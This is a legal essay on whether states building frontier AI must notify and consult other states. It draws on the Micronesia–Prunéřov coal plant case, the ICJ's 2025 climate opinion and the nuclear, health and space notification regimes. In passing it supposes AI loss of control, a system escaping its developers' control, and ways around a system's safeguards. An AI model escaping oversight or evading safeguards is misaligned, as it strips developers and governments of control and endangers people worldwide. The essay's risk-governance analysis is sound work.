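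The Articles would still exclude some outcomes that people fear from AI, such as mass unemployment, a market crash or the manipulation of elections. If half of the 1 in 10,000 chance came from outcomes like these, the remaining chance would be 1 in 20,000, and the country of 5 million would face 25 expected deaths instead of 50. These exclusions would matter much less than the dispute over the probability itself, unless a court also excluded both misuse and loss of control.

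### What a properly informed observer would see

Many sceptics think the whole calculation is speculative, because no AI system has caused a global disaster and the predictions rest on argument and laboratory tests. This objection has some legal support. The International Law Commission wrote that the state of origin does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences and has a duty to prevent harm only if the harm is foreseeable. Just Security notes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while an AI agent's actions may be unpredictable.

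But a state can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict its details. Regulators plan for leaks at chemical plants even though nobody knows which valve will fail. The Commission also wrote that a state cannot wait until everyone recognises an activity as dangerous, and the ICJ's rule requires a state to look for a risk before it knows whether there is one. A state may have reason not to send notice yet if the risk is speculative, but it must still investigate.

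The Commission's test of the properly informed observer protects a state that was merely unlucky, because harm alone does not prove that there was a risk. But the assessment of risk can change while an activity continues. The Commission gave the example of new scientific knowledge that reveals a weakness in a structure everyone had thought safe. New test results for an AI system can have the same effect.

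A properly informed observer of frontier AI would have to know the results of the companies' own tests, which became more alarming in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber risk on 1 September, the first time it had given any model that rating. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. In June, Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can significantly help "well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

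Ratings like these show awareness of a danger. After 1 September, neither OpenAI nor the United States government could plausibly claim that serious cyber harm from Astra was unforeseeable. The companies also have a commercial reason to avoid such ratings, which lead to restrictions on their products. But a frightening rating could also be good advertising, so a government should want to see the tests behind it.

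However, a capability rating shows only what a model could help someone do. The probability of harm also depends on who gets access to the model, what they want, whether its safeguards hold and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A cyber risk rating also doesn't show that the harm would be disastrous in every country. An informed observer could fairly conclude from Astra's rating that many states face a risk of significant harm. The evidence for a disaster in every state is weaker, and Anthropic's conclusion about novel biological weapons, the most obvious route to such a disaster, is evidence against one for that model.

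The probability also depends on whether the assessment assumes that the safeguards work. According to Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers was to have the model's full cyber capabilities. If the government counts that restriction, the estimated risk falls, perhaps below the threshold. But article 9 entitles affected states to discuss preventive measures. A government that concludes it has nobody to consult because it assumes its safeguards will work has settled the main question of the consultation by itself. The British government's assessment of Hinkley Point C led to the same kind of dispute, over how severe an accident it should have assumed. The safer course is to assess the risk with and without the safeguards and send other states both results.

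The Astra case also shows that the timing of notification can depend on whether the ICJ's rule or that of the Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee applies. Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the model would reach the critical level. This wording nearly matches the Committee's test, under which a state must notify others unless it can exclude a significant impact. If that test applied to AI, OpenAI's statement would have given the United States a strong reason to notify other governments that day. Under the ICJ's rule, the United States could have waited for an assessment to confirm the risk, which the company itself did on 1 September. Either way, the release began within 27 days of the first warning, while article 8 gives other states up to six months to reply.

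### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues derive a legal duty without needing a list of affected states. They base it on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment. They cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and European court decisions on public health. They argue that the principle also applies to AI because many experts think AI could cause irreversible harm.

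Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, which the main human rights treaties protect. States must not kill people arbitrarily, and they must also protect people against threats from others. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of these treaties, requires states to respond with due diligence to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. In a case that Torres Strait islanders brought against Australia, it considered dangers from sea-level rise that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, and it requires states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI in this way, including when private companies build it.

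Each step is open to dispute, and the paper itself cites several of the opposing authorities. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. Some scholars confine it to the environment. Others, including the international lawyer James Crawford, accept that it can be read as justifying regulation but not requiring it. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ refused to treat it as reversing the burden of proof. Other critics think regulating AI now would do more harm than good, because its benefits are certain and its existential risks are not. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts precaution under Knightian uncertainty, when a catastrophe is possible but nobody can assign it a probability. That is a good reply for such cases,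 but it supports precaution as a policy and does little to prove that states have accepted it as law.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish that a state must notify every other state. People hold the right to life, and a state that owes them protection must regulate the danger, but it does not follow that the state must send its risk assessment to foreign governments and wait six months for their replies. Among the cases that Druzin and colleagues cite, *Tătar v. Romania* comes closest to a duty to give notice. The European Court of Human Rights faulted Romania for failing to assess industrial risks properly and to inform the public, but Romania owed these duties to people, not to other governments.

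The paper also relies on the *MOX Plant* case, in which Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2001 that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the plant's risks. The order supports sharing information before anyone has proved a danger. But it was a provisional order between two neighbours who were already in court, and it gives no guidance on which of 192 states should receive information about an AI system.

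The argument is more useful for the steps that come before notice. If a state must regulate an uncertain threat to life, it must first study the threat. A government that does not license AI development, and so has no assessment to send to other states, could then no longer treat assessment as optional. The paper also cites a 2017 Inter-American Court of Human Rights opinion that holds states responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities in their territory. The opinion concerned environmental damage, and its extension to AI is the paper's own inference. Once the state had an assessment that showed a risk abroad, the duty to notify would come from the ICJ's rule and article 8. The state would still have to return to the calculation to decide which states face that risk.

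### Would a duty to 192 states cover too much?

Some lawyers may accept the calculation and still think the result absurd, because if one AI system makes every state an affected state, perhaps every coal plant does too, since its emissions add to climate change. But one coal plant adds a tiny share to a harm with millions of sources, while on the argument made here, one AI system could cause most of a catastrophe by itself. Very few other activities could do that. Research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic is probably one, and it does not seem absurd that other governments should hear about that too.

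In its 2001 draft commentary, the Commission discussed the limits of responsibility through *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a British case about a bottled drink. Lord Atkin defined a person's neighbour in law as anyone so closely and directly affected that the person ought reasonably to have them in mind. The case held that a manufacturer owes a duty to whoever ends up drinking from the bottle, however many customers there are and wherever they live. Lord Atkin's test limits the duty by what the manufacturer should foresee, regardless of how many people are affected. This is a reply to a critic who might stress the words "closely and directly" and deny that a data centre in Texas has a close effect on Paraguay.

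Notifying every state is also less work than it seems. A government can send the same assessment to 192 foreign ministries on the same day, and the six-month periods then run at the same time, so the delay is no longer than for one state. None of the 192 has a veto. Consultation is the main burden, because any of them can ask for it under article 9. But the case for hearing from other countries grows with the number of people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if an American AI system endangered everyone equally, about 96% of the people at risk would live under governments with no say over American law.

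The state of origin owes the duty under article 8 to each affected state separately, because of the risk in that state's own territory. If that risk exists in every other state, the state of origin has 192 separate duties. Paraguay, for example, would be entitled to its own copy of the assessment, its own time to reply and its own request for talks. Critics sometimes describe such a duty as "owed to all", which confuses it with an obligation *erga omnes*. An obligation *erga omnes* is owed to the international community as a whole, and every state has a legal interest in whether others observe it, so even a state that is in no danger can complain about a breach.

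International lawyers disagree about whether the duty to prevent environmental harm is also owed to all states (*erga omnes*). Brunnée and Schrijver count who can invoke the duty for areas beyond national jurisdiction among the main unsettled issues. The International Law Commission left the *erga omnes* question open in its 2021 guidelines on protecting the atmosphere because opinions differed. The answer matters a great deal for the high seas, where harm may occur without damaging any particular state. A government worried about an AI catastrophe does not need the question settled, because it can point to a risk in its own territory. It would have to show only that the risk there is large enough, but the state of origin and the company hold most of the evidence for that.

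## What happened when distant states claimed a say over a global harm?

In December 2009 the Federated States of Micronesia, a Pacific country of more than 600 islands, asked the Czech Republic to assess how a coal plant in northern Bohemia would affect the country's islands. Many of them barely rise above the sea, and Micronesia's government feared that the plant's carbon dioxide would help flood them. *Climate EIA Precedent*, an account by Frank Bold, the Czech legal group that advised Micronesia, describes this as the first request of its kind from a state outside the region. The case is a rare test of whether a state can count as affected when a harm is global.

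### The plant and the letters

The power company ČEZ planned to rebuild Prunéřov II, a plant that burned low-grade brown coal (lignite), with three new 250-megawatt units. The Czech environment ministry's presentation of its decision, *Posouzení dopadů na životní prostředí záměru komplexní obnovy elektrárny Prunéřov II* (2010), gives the chronology. ČEZ notified the ministry of the project in June 2008. In March 2009 the ministry sent back ČEZ's environmental report, mainly because it did not deal properly with alternative designs. ČEZ supplied more material in September, and the ministry held a public hearing in the nearby town of Kadaň on 3 December.

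Micronesia's first letter had the same date. According to The Climate Litigation Database's *Micronesia Transboundary EIA Request*, Micronesia relied on section 11(1)(b) of the Czech law on environmental impact assessment and said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the plant would affect its territory. Lopes (2010), in *FSM vs. Czech*, explains that Micronesia used Czech law because the EU directive on impact assessment covers effects "in another Member State", which Micronesia is not. The Czech law defined an affected state as one whose territory "can be affected by significant environmental impacts", and did not explicitly require the state to be in Europe. Greenpeace argued that this wording gave Micronesia standing.

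*Micronesia objects Czech plant, due to sea level rise* (Baroch, 2010) quotes correspondence about the Prunéřov power plant. Andrew Yatilman, who ran Micronesia's environment office, conceded that the plant's emissions alone would not raise the sea, but he thought that with only about 5,000 such plants in the world, each was important enough to assess. He also wrote that Prunéřov was the EU's 18th biggest source of greenhouse gases and emitted 40 times as much carbon dioxide as all of Micronesia. ČEZ replied that the plant's contribution to global warming was entirely marginal and that nobody could prove an effect on developing countries.

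ČEZ was right that the share was small. The ministry expected the rebuilt plant to emit about 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 0.015% of the roughly 33 billion tonnes the world then emitted annually from fossil fuels. But the operator of almost any power plant could make the same defence, and if all of them succeeded, the sea would still rise.

In January 2010 Micronesia sent a second letter, about the plant's efficiency. An inefficient plant burns more coal for the same electricity. EU guidance expected new lignite plants to turn at least 42% of the coal's energy into power, and Micronesia said ČEZ planned only 38%. ČEZ called the project a renovation, for which the guidance accepted 36% to 40%. Micronesia did not oppose modernising the plant, and according to Greenpeace's *Czech Minister of Environment resigns* it wanted a refusal only if ČEZ did not use the best available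 technology.

### What the ministry decided

On 26 January the environment minister, Jan Dusík, announced that the ministry would treat the plant as new and ask an international team to review it. The Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas found that the project met 57 of the 59 requirements in the EU guidance. It missed the requirements on carbon monoxide and on efficiency, which was 40%. The efficiency shortfall would add 205,082 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 4% of the plant's emissions.

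Dusík resigned on 18 March, after the prime minister pressed him to approve the project. His successor, Rut Bízková, approved it on 29 April on condition that ČEZ save 205,082 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year elsewhere for as long as the plant ran. ČEZ had three months to propose measures, which had to go beyond the cuts it already planned and pass an outside check.

Vlk (2010), in *Kompenzační opatření elektráren Prunéřov*, a study for the ministry, put the total to be saved at 5.13 million tonnes, or 25 years' worth. ČEZ offered to close the older Prunéřov I plant in 2018 and to run one of the old units at Prunéřov II for no more than 1,500 hours a year from 2016. Vlk calculated that this would save 9.4 million tonnes by 2023, compared with a scenario in which ČEZ upgraded the old plant to meet stricter pollution limits and kept it running. If ČEZ would have closed the plant anyway, the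 real saving was smaller.

How much of this Micronesia achieved is unclear. Lopes credits it with preventing an early approval. But the ministry had complained about the missing alternatives nine months before Micronesia's first letter arrived, and Czech campaigners were making the same argument about efficiency. The condition also did not depend on harm to the islands. If ČEZ had reached 42% efficiency, it would have owed no savings, although the plant would still have emitted about 4.8 million tonnes a year.

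### Was Micronesia an affected state?

Accounts of the outcome differ. Mongabay, an environmental news site, reported that the ministry had called Micronesia an "affected state". The Climate Litigation Database lists the request as granted. RNZ's *FSM challenge to Czech power plant sets a precedent for others* (2011) makes the weaker claim that the ministry acknowledged Micronesia's interest in protecting the climate.

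The case documents suggest otherwise. The ministry's presentation lists Micronesia as an objector alongside Greenpeace, the regional Green Party and a private company. The ministry did take the objection seriously enough to meet Jan Pretel, a climatologist who had prepared an opinion on the plant's possible effect on Micronesia. But in its formal statement of 29 April, it concluded that the project could not adversely affect the environment or people outside the Czech Republic.

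That conclusion appears in a later judgment by Krajský soud v Ústí nad Labem, the regional court, in its summary of a complaint from Frank Bold, the group that had advised Micronesia. Frank Bold argued that the ministry's conclusion was wrong and that a proper evaluation of cross-border effects was missing. In its own account of the case, the group wrote that the ministry "officially rejected" Micronesia's concerns, though it would have had good reason to claim a victory if there had been one. The field for an affected state is also empty in the official register of assessments, CENIA's *Komplexní obnova elektrárny Prunéřov II 3 x 250MWe*. This proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

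The ministry almost certainly did not recognise Micronesia as an affected state. It considered the plant's effect on the islands without accepting that Micronesia had a right to a transboundary assessment. The reports of success seem to have confused considering the effect with accepting the right.

The ministry's conclusion is also odd for Germany, whose border is less than 25 km from the plant, since the ministry allowed the Prunéřov plants to emit up to 6,250 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Perhaps it meant only that no effect abroad would be significant. The courts did not help Micronesia either. The group Frank Bold challenged the plant's planning permission in a case to which Micronesia was not a party. After a last hearing in December 2014, the regional court dismissed the case, holding that the group could complain only about its own procedural rights.

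### How much of a precedent is it?

Yatilman told RNZ that the case set a precedent for other states affected by distant countries' actions. But it is weak evidence of customary law, because Micronesia claimed a right under a Czech statute and the Czech Republic rejected the claim under the same statute. A court would find no support in the case for a customary duty to notify countries on the other side of the world, but no firm denial of one either, because the ministry's recorded reason was that the plant would do no harm abroad, not that Micronesia was too far away.

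The case is useful mainly as an example of procedure. A Czech ministry more than 12,000 km away received Micronesia's letters, listed it among the objectors and took expert advice on the effect on Micronesia's territory. Micronesia did not need notice from the Czech government to take part, because Czech law had already made the file public. Anyone could download ČEZ's notification and environmental report, the expert's report and the minutes of the hearing from the register, and Micronesia used ČEZ's own efficiency figure against the company.

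The decision also shows a problem with leaving the question to the state of origin, because the ministry deciding on the Czech power plant also decided whether anyone abroad had a right to be heard about it. Article 11 of the 2001 Articles would have offered Micronesia consultations, but it is not binding.

### The ICJ on a harm that everyone causes

It was unclear whether customary law applied to such harm until the ICJ gave its climate opinion in July 2025. Several states had argued that the duty to prevent harm did not apply to climate change, because the harm is global and builds up from many sources. Brunnée notes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that the Court rejected this argument and was unanimous on every part of its formal answer. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts treat them as authoritative statements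 of the law.

The Court sets out its reasoning on global harm in paragraphs 274 to 279. The duty to prevent arises when there is a risk of significant harm to the environment, even if none has happened yet. As in the 2001 Articles, the test combines the probability of the harm with its severity. States must also consider the long-term risks that today's activities may create. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care the state must take.

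The Court also finds that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of different states and companies, even if nobody can work out each state's share. States must therefore assess the possible cumulative effects of activities under their jurisdiction or control. The Court accepts that climate change differs from ordinary cross-border pollution, because every state contributes to it and the danger comes from the sum of all emissions rather than any particular source. But it concludes that the duty still applies to each state, because each contributes to the general risk, although "in markedly different ways".

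By the same reasoning, ČEZ's reply that its plant was marginal would not have freed the Czech Republic from its duty to prevent harm. But a state can have a duty of care toward the climate without having to notify Micronesia, and the Court deals with notice separately.

### What paragraph 299 says

The Court says in paragraph 299 that due diligence "sometimes" obliges a state to notify other states and consult them in good faith about the risks of adverse effects from its conduct. For this obligation to arise, planned activities within the state's jurisdiction or control must create a risk of significant harm, and notification and consultation must be "necessary to determine the appropriate measures to prevent that risk".

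The Court then adds that notification and consultation are "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to deal with harm to the climate system. Its example is a change of policy on exploiting resources linked to greenhouse gas emissions, which would presumably include a decision to open a large new coalfield. Notification and consultation are also particularly warranted for information that states need to co-operate meaningfully against the effects of emissions.

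The condition of necessity lets a reluctant government argue that it already knows how to make an activity safer and doesn't need to ask anyone. The Czech ministry could have argued this about Prunéřov, since it already knew without Micronesia's advice that 42% efficiency was better than 40%. Article 8 of the 2001 Articles has no such condition. It requires the state of origin to notify an affected state because that state is at risk, whether or not the state of origin expects to learn anything from the reply.

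The Court also does not say who must receive the notice. In 2015 it referred to the potentially affected state, but here it refers to "other States". The change may mean only that the Court was no longer thinking of two countries on a river. If it had meant that every state must receive notice of every significant source of emissions, it would surely have said so, because the burden would be enormous. If all the owners of Yatilman's 5,000 plants sought approval to rebuild them, the states of origin would have to send about 960,000 notices. The Court's preference for large policy changes looks like a way to avoid this. A single plant with 0.015% of world emissions would probably not qualify, so even after 2025 Micronesia would struggle to claim a right to notice of a project like Prunéřov II.

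In May 2024, a year before the ICJ gave its opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave one on climate change at the request of a group of small island states. The ICJ took three things from it: the idea of judging probability and severity together, the rule on cumulative effects, and the view that co-operation is a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution. In its paragraph on notification and consultation, however, the ICJ cites only its own 2015 judgment, which suggests that the tribunal had little to add about which states are entitled to notice.

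### Obligations owed to all

The 2025 opinion also addresses whether the duty of prevention is owed to all states (*erga omnes*), which the International Law Commission had left open. Brunnée quotes paragraph 440, where the Court says that states' obligations to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment are owed to all, "in particular the obligation to prevent significant transboundary harm". Any state may therefore hold another responsible for a breach, even before any harm occurs, because a state can break the duty simply by failing to take appropriate action.

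Brunnée infers that states owe all their obligations to prevent harm to all other states, including the procedural ones, which would cover assessment, notification and consultation. This reading is reasonable, but the Court did not say it in those words. The Court was also answering a question about greenhouse gases, so its statement does not settle whether the same is true for a pathogen or a cyberattack.

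Even if Brunnée is right, a duty owed to all states lets more states complain about a breach, but it does not entitle more states to notice. Suppose Costa Rica had properly assessed the road it built beside the San Juan River, confirmed a risk of significant harm to Nicaragua and then said nothing. If the duty to notify is owed to all, Japan could complain and demand that Costa Rica notify Nicaragua. But Japan could not demand its own copy of the assessment, six months to comment on it or a round of talks, because the road posed no risk to Japan.

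This interest could still be useful to a state that fears an AI catastrophe but cannot prove that the risk in its own territory is large enough. If the state of origin had notified nobody, such a state could argue that others were clearly entitled to notice. The argument would be harder to make in court, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it in general. A complaint against either would probably remain diplomatic.

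In climate law, the duty to co-operate offers a different basis for sharing information widely. The Court calls climate change a "common concern" and says that states are legally obliged to co-operate. Under this duty, a state may have to share information that all states need to act together, without anyone first proving who is at risk. But the Court describes a duty to co-operate for the protection of the environment, so a government that wanted to extend it to AI would have to find another source or persuade other states to accept a new rule.

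### A river, the climate and frontier AI

Frontier AI resembles a river dispute in one respect and climate change in another.

| | River | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the risk starts | One state | Every state, unequally | A few states |
| Who is at risk | A few states downstream | Every state, unequally | Potentially every state |
| What one project contributes | Most or all of the harm | A tiny share | Possibly a whole catastrophe, at a low probability |
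| What outsiders can check | The river and the works | Emissions and public project files | Mostly what the company publishes |

The most important lesson from climate change is that the duty to prevent harm applies even when the harm is global. If the duty applies when all states contribute to a danger and nobody can separate their shares, it should presumably also apply when one identifiable company creates the danger. The Court also said that states must assess the cumulative environmental effects of activities in combination. This is useful for AI because the 2001 Articles do not say whether to add up the risks of systems that a government assesses separately.

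ČEZ's defence carries over less well to AI. The plant's 0.015% was its share of a harm that was already happening, so cancelling the Prunéřov project would have made almost no difference to Micronesia. A 0.01% chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe is a small probability of the whole harm, and changing the system before its release could prevent that harm. There is therefore more reason to consult distant states about the system than about one power plant among 5,000.

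A developer can offer a defence like ČEZ's, that if it stops, a rival will build the same thing. This may be true, and it weakens the case for stopping, but it has done badly in climate cases as an excuse for ignoring the duty. Brunnée cites a 2024 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights that a state should not evade its responsibility by pointing to that of others. The defence also has little to do with notice, because if several states are building equally dangerous systems, other governments need to hear from all of them.

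The burden of notice is much lighter for AI than for greenhouse gases. If companies released 20 frontier systems a year, their governments would have to prepare 20 assessments, regardless of how many states received copies. Every state also emits greenhouse gases, so a state that demands notice of other states' power plants must expect the same demand in return. Most states have no frontier AI developer and could ask for notice without having to give it. The few states with developers would bear the whole burden, which is a reason to expect them to resist.

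Offsetting, the main concession at Prunéřov, would be difficult to copy for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide saved at an old plant benefits Micronesia as much as a tonne saved at a new one, so ČEZ could substitute one for the other. Nobody has a similar unit for measuring the risk from AI. A company that released a dangerous system could not make up for it by showing that another of its systems had become safer, unless it could also show how much safer.

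The greatest difference between climate change and AI is how much outsiders can know. Micronesia argued from a public file, and the Court could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, which it treats as the best available science. A government worried about an AI system still in training has no such file. The Court also treats full compliance with the climate treaties as a sign that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties. AI has no such treaty system, so a government could not cite treaty compliance as evidence of its diligence.

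## Can notice go to an international body instead of to each state?

A government that must tell 192 others about a dangerous AI system might prefer to send one notice to an international organisation and have its staff pass it on. Sending 192 copies is easy, so the main advantage is that the government would not need to work out which states are affected. If the organisation forwards every notice to every country, the notice reaches those at risk even when nobody can identify them.

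Whether notice to an international organisation satisfies the law depends on what the organisation does with it. The organisation may forward the whole notice to each affected state, or it may be the recipient itself, with a say over what other governments learn and when. States have agreed to something close to the first arrangement for nuclear accidents and to the second for epidemics.

### What the 2001 Articles allow

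Article 8, on notice before an activity, does not mention international organisations. The International Law Commission let governments choose how to inform each other, but assumed they would normally do so directly, through diplomats. Two states without diplomatic relations may send notice through a third state, such as Switzerland, and a government could presumably use a UN office in the same way. But the go-between only delivers the notice, and the affected state still receives the assessment and has up to six months to reply.

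International organisations play a larger part once the activity is under way. Article 12 requires the states concerned to keep exchanging information that would help prevent harm, and this duty can continue after the activity ends if something dangerous remains, such as nuclear waste. The Commission expected most activities to involve only a few states, which would deal with each other directly, but states may share information that "might affect a large number of States" through other channels, such as competent international organisations.

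That sentence is the closest the Commission came in 2001 to a rule for global risks, but it is weak authority because it appears in the commentary, not in the article, and covers only information exchanged during an activity. The comments on article 8, which discuss how to deliver the first notice, contain nothing like it. The first notice starts the six-month period and gives the affected state its chance to seek changes before the decision. If the organisation delays that notice or leaves something out, the affected state loses much more than it would from the same failure during the activity. This weakens any argument by a government that an organisation suitable for passing on the later information is also suitable for delivering the first notice.

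For AI, much of the useful information would come under article 12 anyway, because companies keep testing and changing a system after they release it, and users discover abilities that the developer missed. A regular summary of such findings, sent to all governments through an organisation, would fit the commentary well. It would not be enough for urgent news, such as a newly discovered way around a system's safeguards, because article 12 requires exchange "in a timely manner".

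Article 4 gives organisations another role, as advisers. States must cooperate in good faith and, "as necessary", ask competent international organisations to help them prevent harm. The International Law Commission noted that the states may have enough technical ability themselves, and that an organisation can help only within the limits of its constitution. The article does not oblige any organisation to respond. Ideally, all the states concerned ask together, but if one is reluctant, the others must still ask for help they need. If a competent organisation existed, a government that could not work out which states an AI system endangered would have a good reason to ask it for help.

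The commentary to article 4 also gives a reason not to let an organisation stand in for the affected states. An affected state may know better than anyone which features of an activity would harm it most, or which parts of its territory are most vulnerable. The Commission was thinking of fragile ecosystems near a border, but a health ministry similarly knows better than an official in Geneva or Vienna which of its hospitals run outdated software.

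The Commission gave organisations a larger role in emergencies, but not consistently. Under article 16 the state of origin must draw up contingency plans, where appropriate together with competent organisations, and the commentary suggests that an organisation set up by the states concerned might coordinate the response best. Article 17, on emergency notification, requires notice only to the state likely to be affected. The Commission based it on a 1997 convention on international rivers, under which a state must warn both the other states and the competent international organisations, but it left out the organisations without giving a reason.

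The rules on disputes show how poorly the Articles suit cases involving many states. If states cannot settle a dispute or agree on how to settle it within six months, article 19 lets any of them ask for a fact-finding commission. Each side normally names one member. If several states on one side cannot agree on a member, each may name its own, and the other side may then name the same number. If one state of origin were in dispute with 192 others that could not agree on a member, the commission could have 385 members, including the chair.

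### The earlier drafts

Barboza wanted states to rely on organisations much more than the final Articles require. His 1989 draft required states to request help from any international organisation that might be able to give it. He listed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the World Health Organization (WHO) and several others, and wrote that states of origin should have to ask them in cases that called for it. A state that failed to ask when help might have been useful would not have met its duty to cooperate. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) softened this to asking "as necessary", the phrase kept in article 4.

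Even Barboza's draft required the state of origin to notify "the affected State or States", not an organisation. The 1996 draft required the state of origin to notify without delay the states likely to be affected, and to notify any others without delay when it learned about them later. Neither draft had a separate procedure for activities that might affect a great many states.

Part of the explanation may be that Barboza expected states to deal with global harms in another way. He discussed activities such as driving and heating homes, which other countries tolerated, perhaps because the harm was common to all of them. He wrote that most of these were already the subject of international negotiations, so he thought it somewhat redundant to discuss them at length. He saw his draft as suitable for a transitional period, mainly because it would oblige states to negotiate. That assumes states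 have noticed the problem and begun to talk.

### Warnings after something has gone wrong

The best-known international bodies that receive notices on behalf of many states deal with emergencies. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the central recipient of notices.

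A state party must give notice when an accident involving its nuclear facilities or activities releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety. It must notify the states that may be physically affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and must also notify the IAEA itself. The first notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident, and the state must promptly follow it with fuller information. The International Law Commission's list of that information includes the cause and expected course of the accident, the make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective steps the state has taken.

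The IAEA must then forward the first message to all parties to the convention, all its member states and any other state that may be affected. It passes on the fuller information to parties and members that ask for it, but the notifying state may supply some of that information in confidence. The notifying state must also respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected party asks for more information or consultations.

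This arrangement deals well with the difficulty of identifying affected states. The state of origin still has to notify the states it thinks are in danger, but if it misjudges the wind and misses some, the IAEA informs them. The IAEA also informs countries that belong to neither the convention nor the agency if fallout may reach them.

The main weakness is that the state of origin has to report the accident first. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No state told the IAEA that it was the source. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals in Russia, but the Russian authorities denied that an accident there had caused it. Another weakness is that the convention makes notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntary.

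Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties, a government must assess unusual health events in its territory by answering four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual or unexpected, might it spread internationally, and might it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice.

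The government owes this notice to the WHO alone. The WHO generally may not share it with other countries until a specified condition is met, for example because it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease has spread across borders, or found evidence that control measures are unlikely to work. It then sends the other parties, in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves. The WHO keeps the notice secret at first because governments fear losing trade and tourism if they report an outbreak, and they may report sooner if the news does not immediately reach every country that could close its border. The drawback is that, during the delay, the WHO knows about a danger that other countries may not know about.

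The WHO can act on other reports without waiting for the government to come forward. It can ask the government to verify them, and the government should give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. In the case of Covid-19, the WHO's office in China noticed on 31 December 2019 a public statement by health officials in Wuhan about cases of viral pneumonia. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January, received some on 3 January and posted details on a restricted website for all parties on 5 January. The parties therefore had details within a week, but only because officials in Wuhan had already published the news.

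In 2024, states amended the Health Regulations to add a higher alert level, called a pandemic emergency, and kept the 24-hour rule. The changes took effect in September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them two months earlier. In January 2025, it had also given notice that it would leave the WHO. A central channel leaves out states that don't join, and for AI the most important member would be the United States.

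A third model grew out of the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power sources in space. Under principle 5, if a spacecraft with a nuclear power source malfunctions and may fall back to Earth, the launching state must inform the "States concerned" in a timely fashion. It should do so as soon as it knows of the malfunction, and update the information more often as re-entry approaches. It must also send the information to the UN Secretary-General. Like fallout from a reactor, debris from a falling satellite could land in any of dozens of countries until the last hours.

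| | Nuclear accident convention | Health Regulations | Space principle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | On parties | On parties | No |
| Trigger | Accident that may cause a significant radioactive release abroad | Event that may be an international health emergency | Nuclear-powered craft malfunctions and may fall to Earth |
| Sender | State whose facility or activity is involved | State where the event occurs | Launching state |
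| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | As soon as the malfunction is known |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO | States concerned, and the UN Secretary-General |
| What the body passes on | First notice to all; details on request | What other states need, once a condition is met | No duty to forward |
| What stays confidential | Details given in confidence | Most of the notice until a condition is met | No exception stated |

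All three models require notice only after something has gone wrong. The rules in this table would not tell a country about a new reactor, a high-security virus laboratory or a satellite before then. The AI equivalent would be a warning that someone had stolen a dangerous system or that it had escaped its developers' control. That warning matters, but it comes after the authorisation that article 8 is meant to delay.

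### Notice before the activity starts

Principle 4 of the space principles also requires the launching state to ensure a thorough safety assessment of the nuclear power source before launch. The state must publish the results before each launch, with a rough launch date if feasible, and tell the Secretary-General how other states can get them. It does not have to work out who is at risk, so this is the closest model for notice of a worldwide danger from AI.

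The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 contains the main binding example. Article 206 applies if a state has reasonable grounds to believe that a planned activity may cause substantial pollution of the sea or significant and harmful changes to it. The state must assess the effects as far as practicable and report the results under article 205, either by publishing the reports or by sending them to the competent international organisations, which "should make them available to all States".

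In 2016, a tribunal applied these articles in a case the Philippines had brought against China over the South China Sea. China had built artificial islands on coral reefs there, and its officials said they had studied the environmental effects thoroughly, but neither the tribunal nor its experts could find a report resembling an environmental impact assessment. The tribunal held that states have some discretion over whether and how to assess, but that the duty to communicate the results is absolute. It found that China had broken article 206. The case shows that a duty to report to the world at large can have legal force, although China rejected the ruling.

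| | Space principle 4 | Law of the sea, articles 205 and 206 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | On parties |
| Trigger | Planned launch with a nuclear power source | Planned activity that may seriously pollute or harm the sea |
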